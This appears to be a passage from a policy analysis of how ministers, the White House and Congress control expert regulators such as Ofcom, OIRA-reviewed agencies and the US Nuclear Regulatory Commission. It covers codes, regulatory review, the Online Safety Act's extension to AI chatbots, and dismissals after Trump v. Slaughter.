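Ministers have been much more active in making regulations. DSIT's *Communications Act 2003* (2026) lists how they used their powers over Ofcom in the year to 19 December 2025. It includes nine sets of regulations under the Online Safety Act and a statement of strategic priorities, which Ofcom must take into account, but no direction on a code. One set added the offences of sending unsolicited genital images and encouraging serious self-harm to those that services must treat as a priority. Ministers could make that choice without knowing how a platform's detection software works.

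### The Information Commissioner's codes

The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, also writes statutory codes on subjects such as data sharing and the design of services for children. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Secretary of State had to lay a finished code before Parliament, which could reject it. In September 2021 the government proposed that the Secretary of State should approve each code before it went to Parliament.

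Elizabeth Denham, then the Commissioner, objected that this would not sufficiently protect the regulator's independence. Government departments are among the largest users of personal data, and the Commissioner has to supervise them as well as companies. Ministerial approval would have let a member of the government veto guidance that applied to the government. This objection would be just as strong if there were no expertise gap between the minister and the regulator.

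In its reply of June 2022, the government kept the proposal for statutory codes. It argued that because these codes carry legal weight, someone accountable to Parliament should have a say in them. It also said the Secretary of State would have to publish reasons for refusing one. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of July 2022 included the approval power, as did the version that replaced it in March 2023. Unlike the Online Safety Act, neither version limited the minister to listed grounds such as national security.

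In late 2023 the government replaced the proposed power to approve the Commissioner's codes with a power to make recommendations, which the Commissioner would not have been bound to follow. The bill did not pass before the 2024 general election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, contains neither power. Instead, the Commissioner must assess a draft code's likely impact and set up a panel of experts and affected people to consider it. Ministers can still make regulations requiring a code on a particular subject.

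Under the final law, a panel checks the Commissioner's work, and its members are more likely than a minister to understand it. This does not fully answer the government's argument about accountability, because nobody elects the panel, but Parliament can still reject a code. No minister ever held the approval power, so the dispute cannot show whether one would have used it well.

### Directions to the nuclear regulator

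The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects British nuclear sites. Section 92 of the *Energy Act 2013* lets the Secretary of State direct how ONR carries out its functions, and give it further directions in the interests of national security. Neither power covers a regulatory decision in a particular case. A third power does, but only for nuclear security purposes and in exceptional circumstances relating to national security.

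According to the *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), the Secretary of State should not be able to overrule ONR's expertise in individual cases. The law makes an exception for security because government may itself have particular expertise in it. For example, a minister might have intelligence about a threat to a site that ONR's inspectors have never seen.

Under the same rule, a minister could order the hypothetical Dam Safety Office to review its safety margins for all dams, but not to allow three metres at one of them. German law similarly limited the economics ministry to issuing general directives to the telecoms agency.

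Ministers must report to Parliament each year on how they used their powers over ONR. Neither UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which covers 2020–21, nor UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2025), which covers 2024–25, lists a direction. Most of the entries are about appointments. In 2020–21 ministers approved several board appointments and a new chief executive, who was also to be chief nuclear inspector. In 2024–25 they appointed a chair and extended the term of the board member responsible for security.

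The first report also records that ministers consented to two documents on nuclear security, the field where ministers know most. Ministers must also approve ONR's strategy, annual plan and codes of practice, so although ONR's individual decisions are protected, ministers have considerable control over the plans and codes that guide them.

These reports may be incomplete. ONR's *Other agreements* page lists a ministerial notice on sensitive nuclear information dated 18 October 2024, which the report for that year does not mention. But the page attributes the notice to a department that the government abolished in 2023, so the date could be wrong.

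### A new chair at the competition authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates mergers and anti-competitive conduct. Ministers can intervene in a merger only on a few public interest grounds, such as media plurality and the stability of the financial system. When a case goes to a full investigation, members of an independent panel decide the outcome. But the business secretary appoints the chair, and the government issues a "strategic steer", a non-binding statement of the priorities it wants the CMA to consider.

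On 21 January 2025 the government announced that Marcus Bokkerink, who had chaired the CMA since 2022, was leaving. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him as interim chair. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. The government published a draft steer in February and the final version in May, asking the CMA to put more emphasis on growth and investment.

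The CMA promised faster, more predictable and more proportionate merger reviews without ministers having to direct it to do so or overrule any of its decisions. Ministers only had to judge whether the chair shared their aims, which did not require them to understand the economics of any merger.

It is uncertain how much the new chair changed. Sarah Cardell, the chief executive, had announced a review of the CMA's approach to merger remedies in November 2024, two months before Bokkerink left. The Prime Minister had already said publicly that regulators should take growth as seriously as investors do, so the CMA may have been responding to political pressure before the chair was replaced. It may also have decided for itself that its approach needed changing. The chair does not decide full merger investigations, so the appointment most plausibly affected the CMA's general priorities, and perhaps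 the leaders of other regulators, who could see that the chair had been replaced.

Regulators received another warning that month. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* describes a report the government commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. He recommended that departments use their strategic guidance to encourage safe AI innovation, and that regulators publish what they had done to support it. He suggested that, if this failed, the government consider a central body with the power to license trials of AI products, overriding sector regulations. The government endorsed all of his recommendations. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, thought a regulator that put protecting rights ahead of innovation could be "sidelined and overridden".

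Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK sees a pattern of the government using its "powers to direct regulators" (quoted in Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). At the CMA, the government relied on its power of appointment instead.

### Rewriting the Online Safety Act by regulation

In 2026 ministers gained a way to change Ofcom's remit without a new Act. People had used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the problem because the Online Safety Act covered chatbots only if they searched the live internet or let users share content with one another. A chatbot that did neither, and answered only from its underlying model, was outside the Act even if it produced the same illegal image.

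*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says that the government identified this uneven coverage after working with Ofcom. Ofcom's knowledge therefore helped ministers find the gap, and the new power was not a way of overruling the regulator.

The government added a power to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to cover more AI services, impose duties on them and give Ofcom matching functions. British lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulation a "Henry VIII" power. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* describes a broader amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would let ministers modify existing Acts to limit children's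 access to particular online services. That bill had also become law by late May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026).

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends the AI power mainly on grounds of speed. Chatbots change quickly, and without the power ministers would have to wait for another suitable bill. The government also could not write detailed duties into this bill, because it had not finished consulting and did not yet know which measures would work. It argued that the power was predictable because ministers may use it only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI in priority offences, and because the new duties must resemble existing ones. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

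Critics answer that approval is a weak check when Parliament can only accept or reject regulations. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the changes could amount to a third of the existing Act. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a peer complained that regulations often reached the House without a useful explanation or any impact assessment. Without these, members also lack some of the expertise they need to judge the technical rules they vote on.

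Another objection is that, after the vote, companies may find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of members of Parliament. They may also find the rules easier to challenge, since British courts can quash regulations but not an Act. Owen Bennett, a former Ofcom official, worries that the public will lose trust in the Act if its content depends on "the minister of the day".

Some of the people Yan interviewed were less alarmed. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer, pointed out that ministers could already extend the list of offences by regulation, and Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, noted that the new powers apply to specific harms. Limiting the AI power to illegal content constrains ministers, but Woods also sees the limit as a defect. Some of the main worries about chatbots involve addiction and mental health, which regulations under the power cannot address unless the content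 or conduct is illegal.

A minister needs much less technical knowledge to decide that the Act should cover chatbots than to judge a draft code. The minister has to know that people are using chatbots to make illegal images and that the law does not cover every chatbot, and Ofcom can supply both facts. But the regulations can also set thresholds, exempt some services and specify duties, and ministers who write those details themselves will need the same knowledge as Ofcom's code writers. They can avoid this by setting a broad duty in the regulations and leaving Ofcom to write the code, which the power also permits.

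## Records of White House and congressional review

British ministers have rarely used their formal powers over individual codes, so there are few cases to count. In the United States, the White House examines several hundred draft rules a year, and Congress has cancelled about forty finished ones since 1996. Both kinds of review leave public records that political scientists can analyse statistically.

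### How the White House reviews a draft rule

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing draft rules in 1981. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, still supplies the basic procedure. Acs (2025), in *Mapping the Political Contours of the Regulatory State*, and Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, describe how it works:

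1. The agency lists the planned rule in a public catalogue, the Unified Agenda, and states whether it considers the rule "significant". A rule can be significant because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or because it raises legal or policy issues that matter to the president.
2. OIRA decides whether to review the rule. It can skip one that the agency calls significant, or call in one that the agency doesn't.
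3. The agency sends OIRA the draft, with a cost-benefit analysis if the economic effect is large. OIRA's career staff, mostly economists, examine it and alert interested people in the White House.
4. Companies, campaign groups and anyone else can ask OIRA for a meeting, which OIRA has to record publicly.
5. OIRA accepts the draft, asks for changes or returns it. The agency can also withdraw it.
6. The agency publishes the proposal, collects public comments and revises the text. OIRA can then review the final version before it becomes law.

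OIRA has no formal power to rewrite a rule, but it can hold a draft indefinitely. In practice this gives it a veto, which it uses to bargain for changes, and agencies usually make the ones it suggests.

The order allows 90 days for a review, plus extensions. ACUS (2014), the federal body that studies administrative procedure, calculated that reviews took an average of 50 days between 1994 and 2011. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB* puts the typical review at about two and a half months. OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

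### What changes during review

OIRA's records show whether a rule changed during review but not how much, so they don't distinguish a corrected comma from a rewritten safety standard. Haeder and Yackee therefore used text-comparison software to measure how much each final rule differed from the draft the agency sent to OIRA. They looked only at the last review before publication, after the agency had dealt with public comments.

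Haeder and Yackee's sample contained 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Interest groups lobbied OIRA on only 126 of them. Among the lobbied rules that the researchers could analyse, an average of 18% of the text changed, and the median was 11%. Since groups probably choose to lobby on rules they think they can change, the researchers also modelled which rules attracted lobbying.

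Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change in a rule, so twenty groups would be associated with about 12 points. Each additional meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more. Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups, but that estimate was larger than the industry one, at about 5 points, and very imprecise (a standard error of 3.3). The study is therefore good evidence that rules change more when industry lobbies alone, but poor evidence that public interest groups have less influence when they lobby alone.

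Two of the changes show what lobbying might achieve. After drug industry groups lobbied OIRA on a Food and Drug Administration rule, the final version gave an asthma drug another year before the rule applied to it. A union of administrative judges lobbied on a rule about their hearings, and the final version dropped a required minimum number of cases per year. OIRA's generalists could judge a deadline or a workload without knowing medicine or benefits law.

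The closest thing to a test of technical difficulty uses a rule's length, which Haeder and Yackee call complexity. Each additional 10,000 words was associated with about one percentage point less change. This could mean that OIRA has less control over complicated rules, but it could also be because the same amount of rewriting changes a smaller share of a longer rule. Rewriting 500 words changes 5% of a 10,000-word rule and only 0.5% of a 100,000-word one. Length is also a poor measure of technicality, since a long rule may consist mostly of definitions and replies to comments.

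A better test would compare OIRA's changes to rules that involve more and less science. *A Place for Agency Expertise* cites the law professor Peter Strauss's distinction between science-intensive rules and common-sense ones, such as rules on berry baskets. If OIRA changed the substance of common-sense rules but only the deadlines and wording of scientific ones, that would be good evidence that having less expertise than the agencies limits its control.

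The amount of text changed also doesn't show whether a rule became stricter or weaker. The Regulatory Review's *Does Presidential Ideology Influence OIRA Review?* describes a later study in which Haeder and Yackee found that OIRA consistently changed liberal agencies' rules. They took this as support for the view that OIRA pushes towards less regulation. The finding fits less well with the theory that OIRA simply carries out the current president's agenda.

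### Too few reviewers

OIRA's control also depends on how many staff it has. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, analysed more than 22,000 reviewed regulations. Politics and capacity both affected how long reviews took, and reviews took longer when OIRA was short of staff and overworked. Low capacity also made it harder for the president to speed up priority rules, so it can delay even rules that the White House and the agency both want.

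By 2011, President Obama's jobs council was complaining that OIRA had shrunk by half, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss approves more proposals unchecked, but OIRA often responds to overload by taking longer.

Bolton and colleagues' main results concern staff numbers and workload, so they don't show whether control weakened as rules became more technical. Hiring ten more economists would shorten the queue of rules awaiting review, but it might not help OIRA much with a dispute about toxicology.

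### How agencies respond to the threat of review

OIRA doesn't review every rule, so an agency has to guess whether anyone will check its draft. Acs models this as a game in which the agency chooses between the version of a rule it prefers and one the president would accept, and the president decides whether to spend effort inspecting it. The president would waste that effort if the agency always chose the acceptable version, but the agency would have no reason to choose it if the president never inspected. Both sides therefore act partly at random.

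Suppose that, compared with writing a version OIRA would accept, an agency gains 1 if its preferred version gets through unreviewed and loses 3 if OIRA catches it. OIRA then has to review one rule in four to make the agency indifferent between the two versions. If a wider disagreement raises the gain to 3, OIRA has to review half of the rules. A high review rate should therefore be a sign of disagreement.

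Acs uses this idea to estimate the political position of 69 agencies under Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Trump (first term). The estimates depend on how each president's OIRA treated the same agency, after allowing for the share of rules that the agency called significant. An agency looks politically distant from a president if OIRA often called in for review rules that the agency had listed as insignificant.

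Agencies further from the president also produced less regulation, measured in pages of final rules. One unit of distance was associated with about 5% to 20% less output, depending on which rules Acs counted. Obama and Trump are 0.76 units apart, so an agency that moved that much further from the president would produce about 4% to 16% less.

Acs acknowledges that these figures don't prove that review caused the decline. The measure of distance comes from review decisions, and review itself might shorten rules. The relationship also appeared among rules that OIRA had not reviewed as proposals, as one would expect if agencies anticipate review. But budgets and political appointees could produce the same pattern.

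Other evidence on anticipation is mixed. In a working paper covering nearly two hundred agencies and three administrations, Acs found that agencies accommodated presidents more where OIRA targeted them more. *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (Acs and Cameron, 2013) examined how many rules 25 agencies produced between 1995 and 2010. It found no evidence that heavy review reduced the number of economically significant rules, or that agencies split large rules into small ones to avoid review. The Bush administration seemed to reduce the number of less costly rules, but Acs and Cameron attribute this to its agency appointments. These results may be compatible, since an agency could write the same number of rules but make each one more acceptable to the president.

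Agencies can also avoid review by not writing a rule. The Department of Education, for example, set out its sexual harassment policies in guidance to schools and colleges, which Acs describes as binding in practice. As a result, the department looks more moderate in his estimates than in studies of its staff.

None of this tests whether technical rules are harder to control. Acs's statistical model gives each agency its own baseline rate of review, and those baselines would include any lasting tendency for OIRA to review technical agencies less often.

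### How Congress cancels a finished rule

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send each new rule to Congress. Members then have roughly 60 sitting days to use a special procedure for cancelling it. Both chambers must pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority. Opponents in the Senate can't filibuster the resolution, so it doesn't need the 60 votes out of 100 that a bill normally needs. The president then signs or vetoes the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

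A cancelled rule loses legal force, as if it had never taken effect. The agency also can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Congress can't amend the rule or cancel only part of it. If the hypothetical Dam Safety Office wrote forty pages of sound inspection standards and one unreasonable deadline, Congress would have to accept or reject all of it, and after a rejection the Office might not risk reissuing the standards.

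Congress has used the Act in bursts because the president can veto its resolutions. Presidents rarely agree to cancel rules written by their own appointees, and Obama vetoed all five resolutions that reached him. But when a rule reaches Congress too near the end of a session, the period for cancelling it starts again in the next session. A new president can therefore sign resolutions against rules from the last months of the previous administration.

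| Year | Rules cancelled | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2016 | 1 | The one case was in 2001, after Bush succeeded Clinton |
| 2017 | 15 | Republicans held the presidency and both chambers after Obama |
| 2018 | 1 | The same party still held all three |
| 2021 | 3 | Democrats held the presidency and both chambers after Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Republicans held the presidency and both chambers after Biden |

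In 2025 Congress also applied the Act to more kinds of decisions. It cancelled three permissions that had let California set its own vehicle emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, had concluded that these were not rules under the Act. It also cancelled several plans for managing federal land.

Agencies can easily anticipate a control that depends on a change of government. In another working paper, covering 1984 to 2012, Acs found that agencies tended to complete controversial proposals before a presidential transition. The Act gives them a reason to finish by the middle of an election year.

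Congress has used the Act both to block rules before they took effect and to reverse rules already in force. The counts don't show whether Congress found technical rules harder to control. Members can cancel a rule while knowing very little about it, and the rules cancelled in 2025 include efficiency standards for water heaters and commercial refrigerators. Those votes show that technical content does not protect a rule, but they don't show whether members understood the rules they cancelled.

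### Many committees and one president

Congress can rarely cancel an agency's action by law if the president objects (Acs 2019, *Congress and Administrative Policymaking*). It therefore also relies on budgets and oversight by its committees, which hold hearings and question officials.

Oversight by more committees does not seem to give Congress more control over an agency. Clinton, Lewis and Selin's *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014) surveyed federal executives about who influenced their agencies' policies, and nearly 2,000 executives in 128 agencies and bureaus took part (Vanderbilt University, *Restructuring congressional oversight*, 2014). The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence Congress had compared with the president.

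One plausible reason is that committees want different things. If one committee asked the Dam Safety Office for cheaper electricity, another for healthier rivers and a third for fewer inspections, the Office could satisfy whichever one it agreed with. The White House is more likely to make a single demand. Clinton (2013) sees a tension between dividing oversight among committees and Congress's ability to respond collectively to the president. Individual members may still like the division because a committee seat lets them show voters that they are active on an issue.

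The result depends on executives' perceptions, which is also a weakness of Ossege's interviews. Congress may assign more committees to controversial fields where presidents are unusually active. Clinton and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing answers within agencies as well as between them, but it is hard to remove entirely.

Their finding is about the number of overseers, not how technical the subject is, so it doesn't show whether expertise protects an agency from Congress. Expertise could still make the problem worse. The Cato Institute's *The Case for Congressional Regulatory Review* argues that Congress has let its oversight weaken while the White House built up OIRA, and proposes giving Congress its own new capacity to evaluate rules. A single expert office could at least give different committees the same analysis.

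### Executive Order 14215

For decades, presidents exempted independent agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from OIRA review. Congress designed these agencies to be more independent of the president than ordinary departments. President Trump ended the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025).

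The order requires independent agencies to send OIRA their significant draft rules, both proposed and final, before publication. They had to start within 60 days. The Federal Reserve keeps its exemption for monetary policy but not for its regulation of banks.

Besides requiring review of drafts, the order has the budget director set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and lets the director stop an agency from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Each agency must also create a post for a White House liaison and submit its strategic plan for clearance.

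Its section on legal interpretation may matter most for specialist regulators. Executive branch employees may not advance a reading of the law that contradicts the president or the attorney general, unless one of them authorises it. Many disputes over safety rules depend partly on the meaning of a statutory word such as "adequate". The White House can settle that question without judging the engineering. Similarly, the European Commission was more willing to challenge its medicines experts on a point of law.

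OIRA was using its new role by May 2025, when it finished reviewing a proposal on the bodies that certify radio devices, the first FCC rule it had reviewed since 1982, according to Ballotpedia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now submit guidance as well as rules to OIRA, which decides which are significant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, started a public tracker in May 2026 to show how this affects the commission's timetable.

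Little information about the results so far is public. An entry in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives a rule's title, stage, arrival date and any legal deadline, but not what the reviewers want to change. Researchers could compare the independent agencies' drafts with their final rules, as Haeder and Yackee did for other agencies. Bolton and colleagues' findings suggest that delays will grow unless OIRA's staff grows with its workload.

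The next president can reverse an order like this, but the legal basis for White House control became stronger in 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, finds some consequences of the ruling potentially troubling but welcomes its support for presidential oversight of independent agencies' rules (*Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

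### Accountability, delay and lobbying

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) defends the order by arguing that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, whom voters elect. Voters can punish a president whose regulators behave badly, although they can't vote out a commissioner. Elena Kagan made a less partisan case for presidential control in 2001, before she joined the Supreme Court. She argued that presidents with very different aims could all use central review, including to promote regulation, as Open Casebook's *Presidential Controls* explains.

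Supporters also think review protects agencies from the industries they regulate. A bank has good reason to spend years cultivating its own regulator, but it gains less from cultivating OIRA, which spends little of its time on banks. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* adds that OIRA consults several agencies, so one captured agency is less likely to get its way. On this argument, a generalist reviewer's lack of specialist knowledge is partly an advantage.

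Critics reply that industry lobbies OIRA anyway. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of the participants in the meetings it studied represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Of the reviews during which outsiders lobbied, 12% lasted more than 120 days. ACUS also found that some rules had been with OIRA for over a year, far longer than the 50-day average.

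The attendance figures are clearer evidence of unequal use of OIRA than of unequal influence, because OIRA meets anyone who asks and companies can afford to ask more often. The figures also do not show that an agency would listen to industry less without review. The delays are better evidence against review, although a delay can be worthwhile if it prevents a bad rule.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for the accountability argument. Haeder and Yackee suggest that presidents can use review to do favours for interest groups because few people notice the review. Voters can't hold a president responsible for weakening a rule if they don't know who weakened it. Publishing each change OIRA requests, and the reasons for it, would make the argument much stronger.

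Steinzor (2012) would go further and end White House review of individual rules, because presidents can already control agencies through the people they appoint to lead them. The Bush administration's record in Acs and Cameron's study gives some support to this argument. But presidents don't seem to treat appointments and review as alternatives. In another working paper, covering more than a hundred agencies, Acs found that presidents reviewed more rules from agencies where they had placed more political appointees.

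## Dismissal and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A president who cannot understand an agency's analysis can still replace the people who approve it. For ninety years, American law restricted this power at independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Commissioners served fixed terms, and at most of these agencies the president could remove them only for a cause listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held this restriction unconstitutional at one agency, and its reasoning applies to nearly all the others.

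### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition. Its five seats have seven-year terms, and no more than three members can belong to one party. The statute allowed the president to remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the conduct listed in the statute.

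Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without alleging misconduct. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court, so Congress could limit the president's power to fire commissioners.

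Six of the Supreme Court's nine justices overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to exercise it, and that voters can hold the president responsible for those subordinates only if the president can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and Roberts classed all three as executive power. He also argued that protecting an agency from the president does not take politics out of it, because the agency tends to become more obedient to Congress instead.

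Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, and questioned whether experts had ever really run these agencies. Humphrey seems to have got the job mainly because he was loyal to the Republican Party, and even technical experts have to trade off competing values. But Gorsuch also doubted that Congress would have given the agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves limits on removal to Congress and the president, who had relied on the 1935 decision to build dozens of agencies. She also pointed out that the agencies' other protections depend on those limits. A cap on members from one party achieves little if the president can fire everyone from the other party, and a long term does not build expertise if it can end on any day. Her first example of work that politicians had chosen to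 keep at a distance from party politics was managing nuclear energy.

### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, stay in office while she challenges her removal. Trump had tried to fire her over allegations of mortgage fraud. The justices ruled for her because he had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. They did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removing her.

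Roberts explained that if any alleged misstep could cost governors their jobs, the risk would weigh on them when they decided what to say and how to vote. He wrote that the appearance of independence mattered as well as the fact. He was describing anticipated obedience, and the same concern would apply to a commissioner deciding whether a reactor is safe. But the Federal Reserve's exception rests on its resemblance to two national banks that early Congresses deliberately kept out of presidents' control, while the NRC has existed only since 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls *Cook* the only exception so far.

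### Officials below the top

Most of a regulator's technical knowledge belongs to people well below the commissioners. American law divides them into "inferior officers", who have some legal authority but answer to an agency head, and ordinary civil servants. *Slaughter* did not decide whether Congress can still protect either group from dismissal. Supreme Court decisions going back to 1886 allow Congress to protect some inferior officers. But Roberts approvingly quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs down to the lowest officers, and in court the government did not deny that its argument extended to inferior officers. Gillian Metzger, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was unusually broad and made no exception for the civil service.

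The law professor Zachary Price thinks this unsettled question matters more than the one the Court answered. In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* (Yale Journal on Regulation), he argues that a fired commissioner will usually find another good job, while career staff depend more on their salaries and are easier to threaten. He also argues that protecting career staff leaves the president in control, because their superiors can normally overrule them.

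Overruling a regulator's experts exposes a minister to political criticism that dismissing them avoids. If the engineers at the hypothetical Dam Safety Office recommend two metres, a minister who wants three has to reject their written analysis and defend doing so. If the minister can replace the engineers, the next team may recommend three metres, and the file will contain no disagreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that needs a vote from the minority party. A quorum rule would discourage mass dismissals, since a president who fired too many members would stop the agency from acting. Congress faces the same limit if it creates an AI regulator with executive powers.

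### The orders and the dismissal

Congress set up the NRC to separate nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, after the Atomic Energy Commission had handled both. The NRC has five members and needs three for a quorum. The president's campaign to change it began more than a year before the ruling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2025 | Executive Order 14215 extends White House review of draft rules to independent agencies |
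| 23 May 2025 | Executive Order 14300 tells the NRC to rewrite its rules and reorganise its staff |
| 13 June 2025 | Trump fires Commissioner Christopher Hanson |
| December 2025 | Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver join, bringing the commission back to five members |
| 8 January 2026 | The NRC announces Nieh as chairman |
| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court decides *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| 1 July 2026 | The NRC proposes a broad overhaul of reactor licensing |
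| October 2026 | The NRC issues what it calls its first major change to reactor rules since Order 14300 |
| 17 November 2026 | The NRC publishes a rule narrowing the work of its expert safety committee |

Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), reports that operators completed 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this decline to excessive caution. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running, and it enforces these deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge. It also requires staff cuts, though it allows some teams to grow, including those that license new reactors.

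A president can set a deadline without knowing nuclear engineering, but the order also takes a position on the science of radiation. The NRC assumes that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, with no safe level, and so requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The order says this model lacks a sound scientific basis and directs the NRC to reconsider it, but leaves the NRC to work out the new limits.

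Three weeks later, Hanson received a two-line email that ended his appointment immediately and gave no reason. NOTUS published the email. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, although one chair resigned in 2012 after political pressure. Trump had first appointed Hanson, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, and Hanson's current term ran until 2029. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)).

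JD Supra's *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) notes that Hanson did not challenge the removal. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, leaving only the three members needed for a quorum. Nieh, now the chairman, then joined for the term ending in June 2029 and so appears to hold Hanson's old seat.

After the ruling, a commissioner in Hanson's position would have little basis for a lawsuit. *Slaughter* formally concerns only the FTC, but the energy lawyer Scott Segal, quoted by Bracewell (2026), says the NRC performs exactly the functions that the Court called executive.

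### Changes in licensing and rules

In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after a 14-month review. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece defending the changes at the agency, compares this with an earlier estimate of 36 months and with the nearly four years the NRC took to license two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

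The 14 months were measured, but on one project, and the 36 months were only a forecast. The Vogtle licences also covered both construction and operation, while the new permit covers only construction. A fair test would compare many reviews of the same type and count the staff hours spent on each. Some reviews are still getting longer. The NRC recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

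Rewriting the rules has taken longer than the president wanted. The order called for proposals by February 2026 and final rules by 23 November. The NRC did not publish its broad licensing proposal until 1 July. The proposal is 553 pages long and contains 17 measures. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal came two days after *Slaughter*, but the NRC must have written most of it before the ruling.

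The rule that the NRC finalised in October lets companies reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have already tested. Under the November rule, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, would no longer routinely examine licence renewals or review the NRC's safety research every three years. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman has publicly supported it, but it would remove a source of expert criticism that Congress and the courts could have used. The NRC has also proposed dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Administrația Trump anulează regulile care impun centralelor nucleare să mențină nivelul*.

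These rules all change what the NRC requires or who checks its work, but they are not yet evidence that reactors have become more or less safe.

### Judging the person or the result

A president who fires a commissioner can judge the person's aims or the agency's results without understanding its analysis, as could the British ministers who replaced the competition authority's chair. The White House's remark about rowing was about Hanson's aims, and Order 14300's count of reactors was about the NRC's results.

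Licensing speed is easy to judge within a year or two, but serious accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of a regulator's care. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year under a careful regulator and a 1 in 2,000 chance under a careless one. Over a four-year presidency, the chance of at least one accident would be about 4% under the careful regulator and 18% under the careless one.

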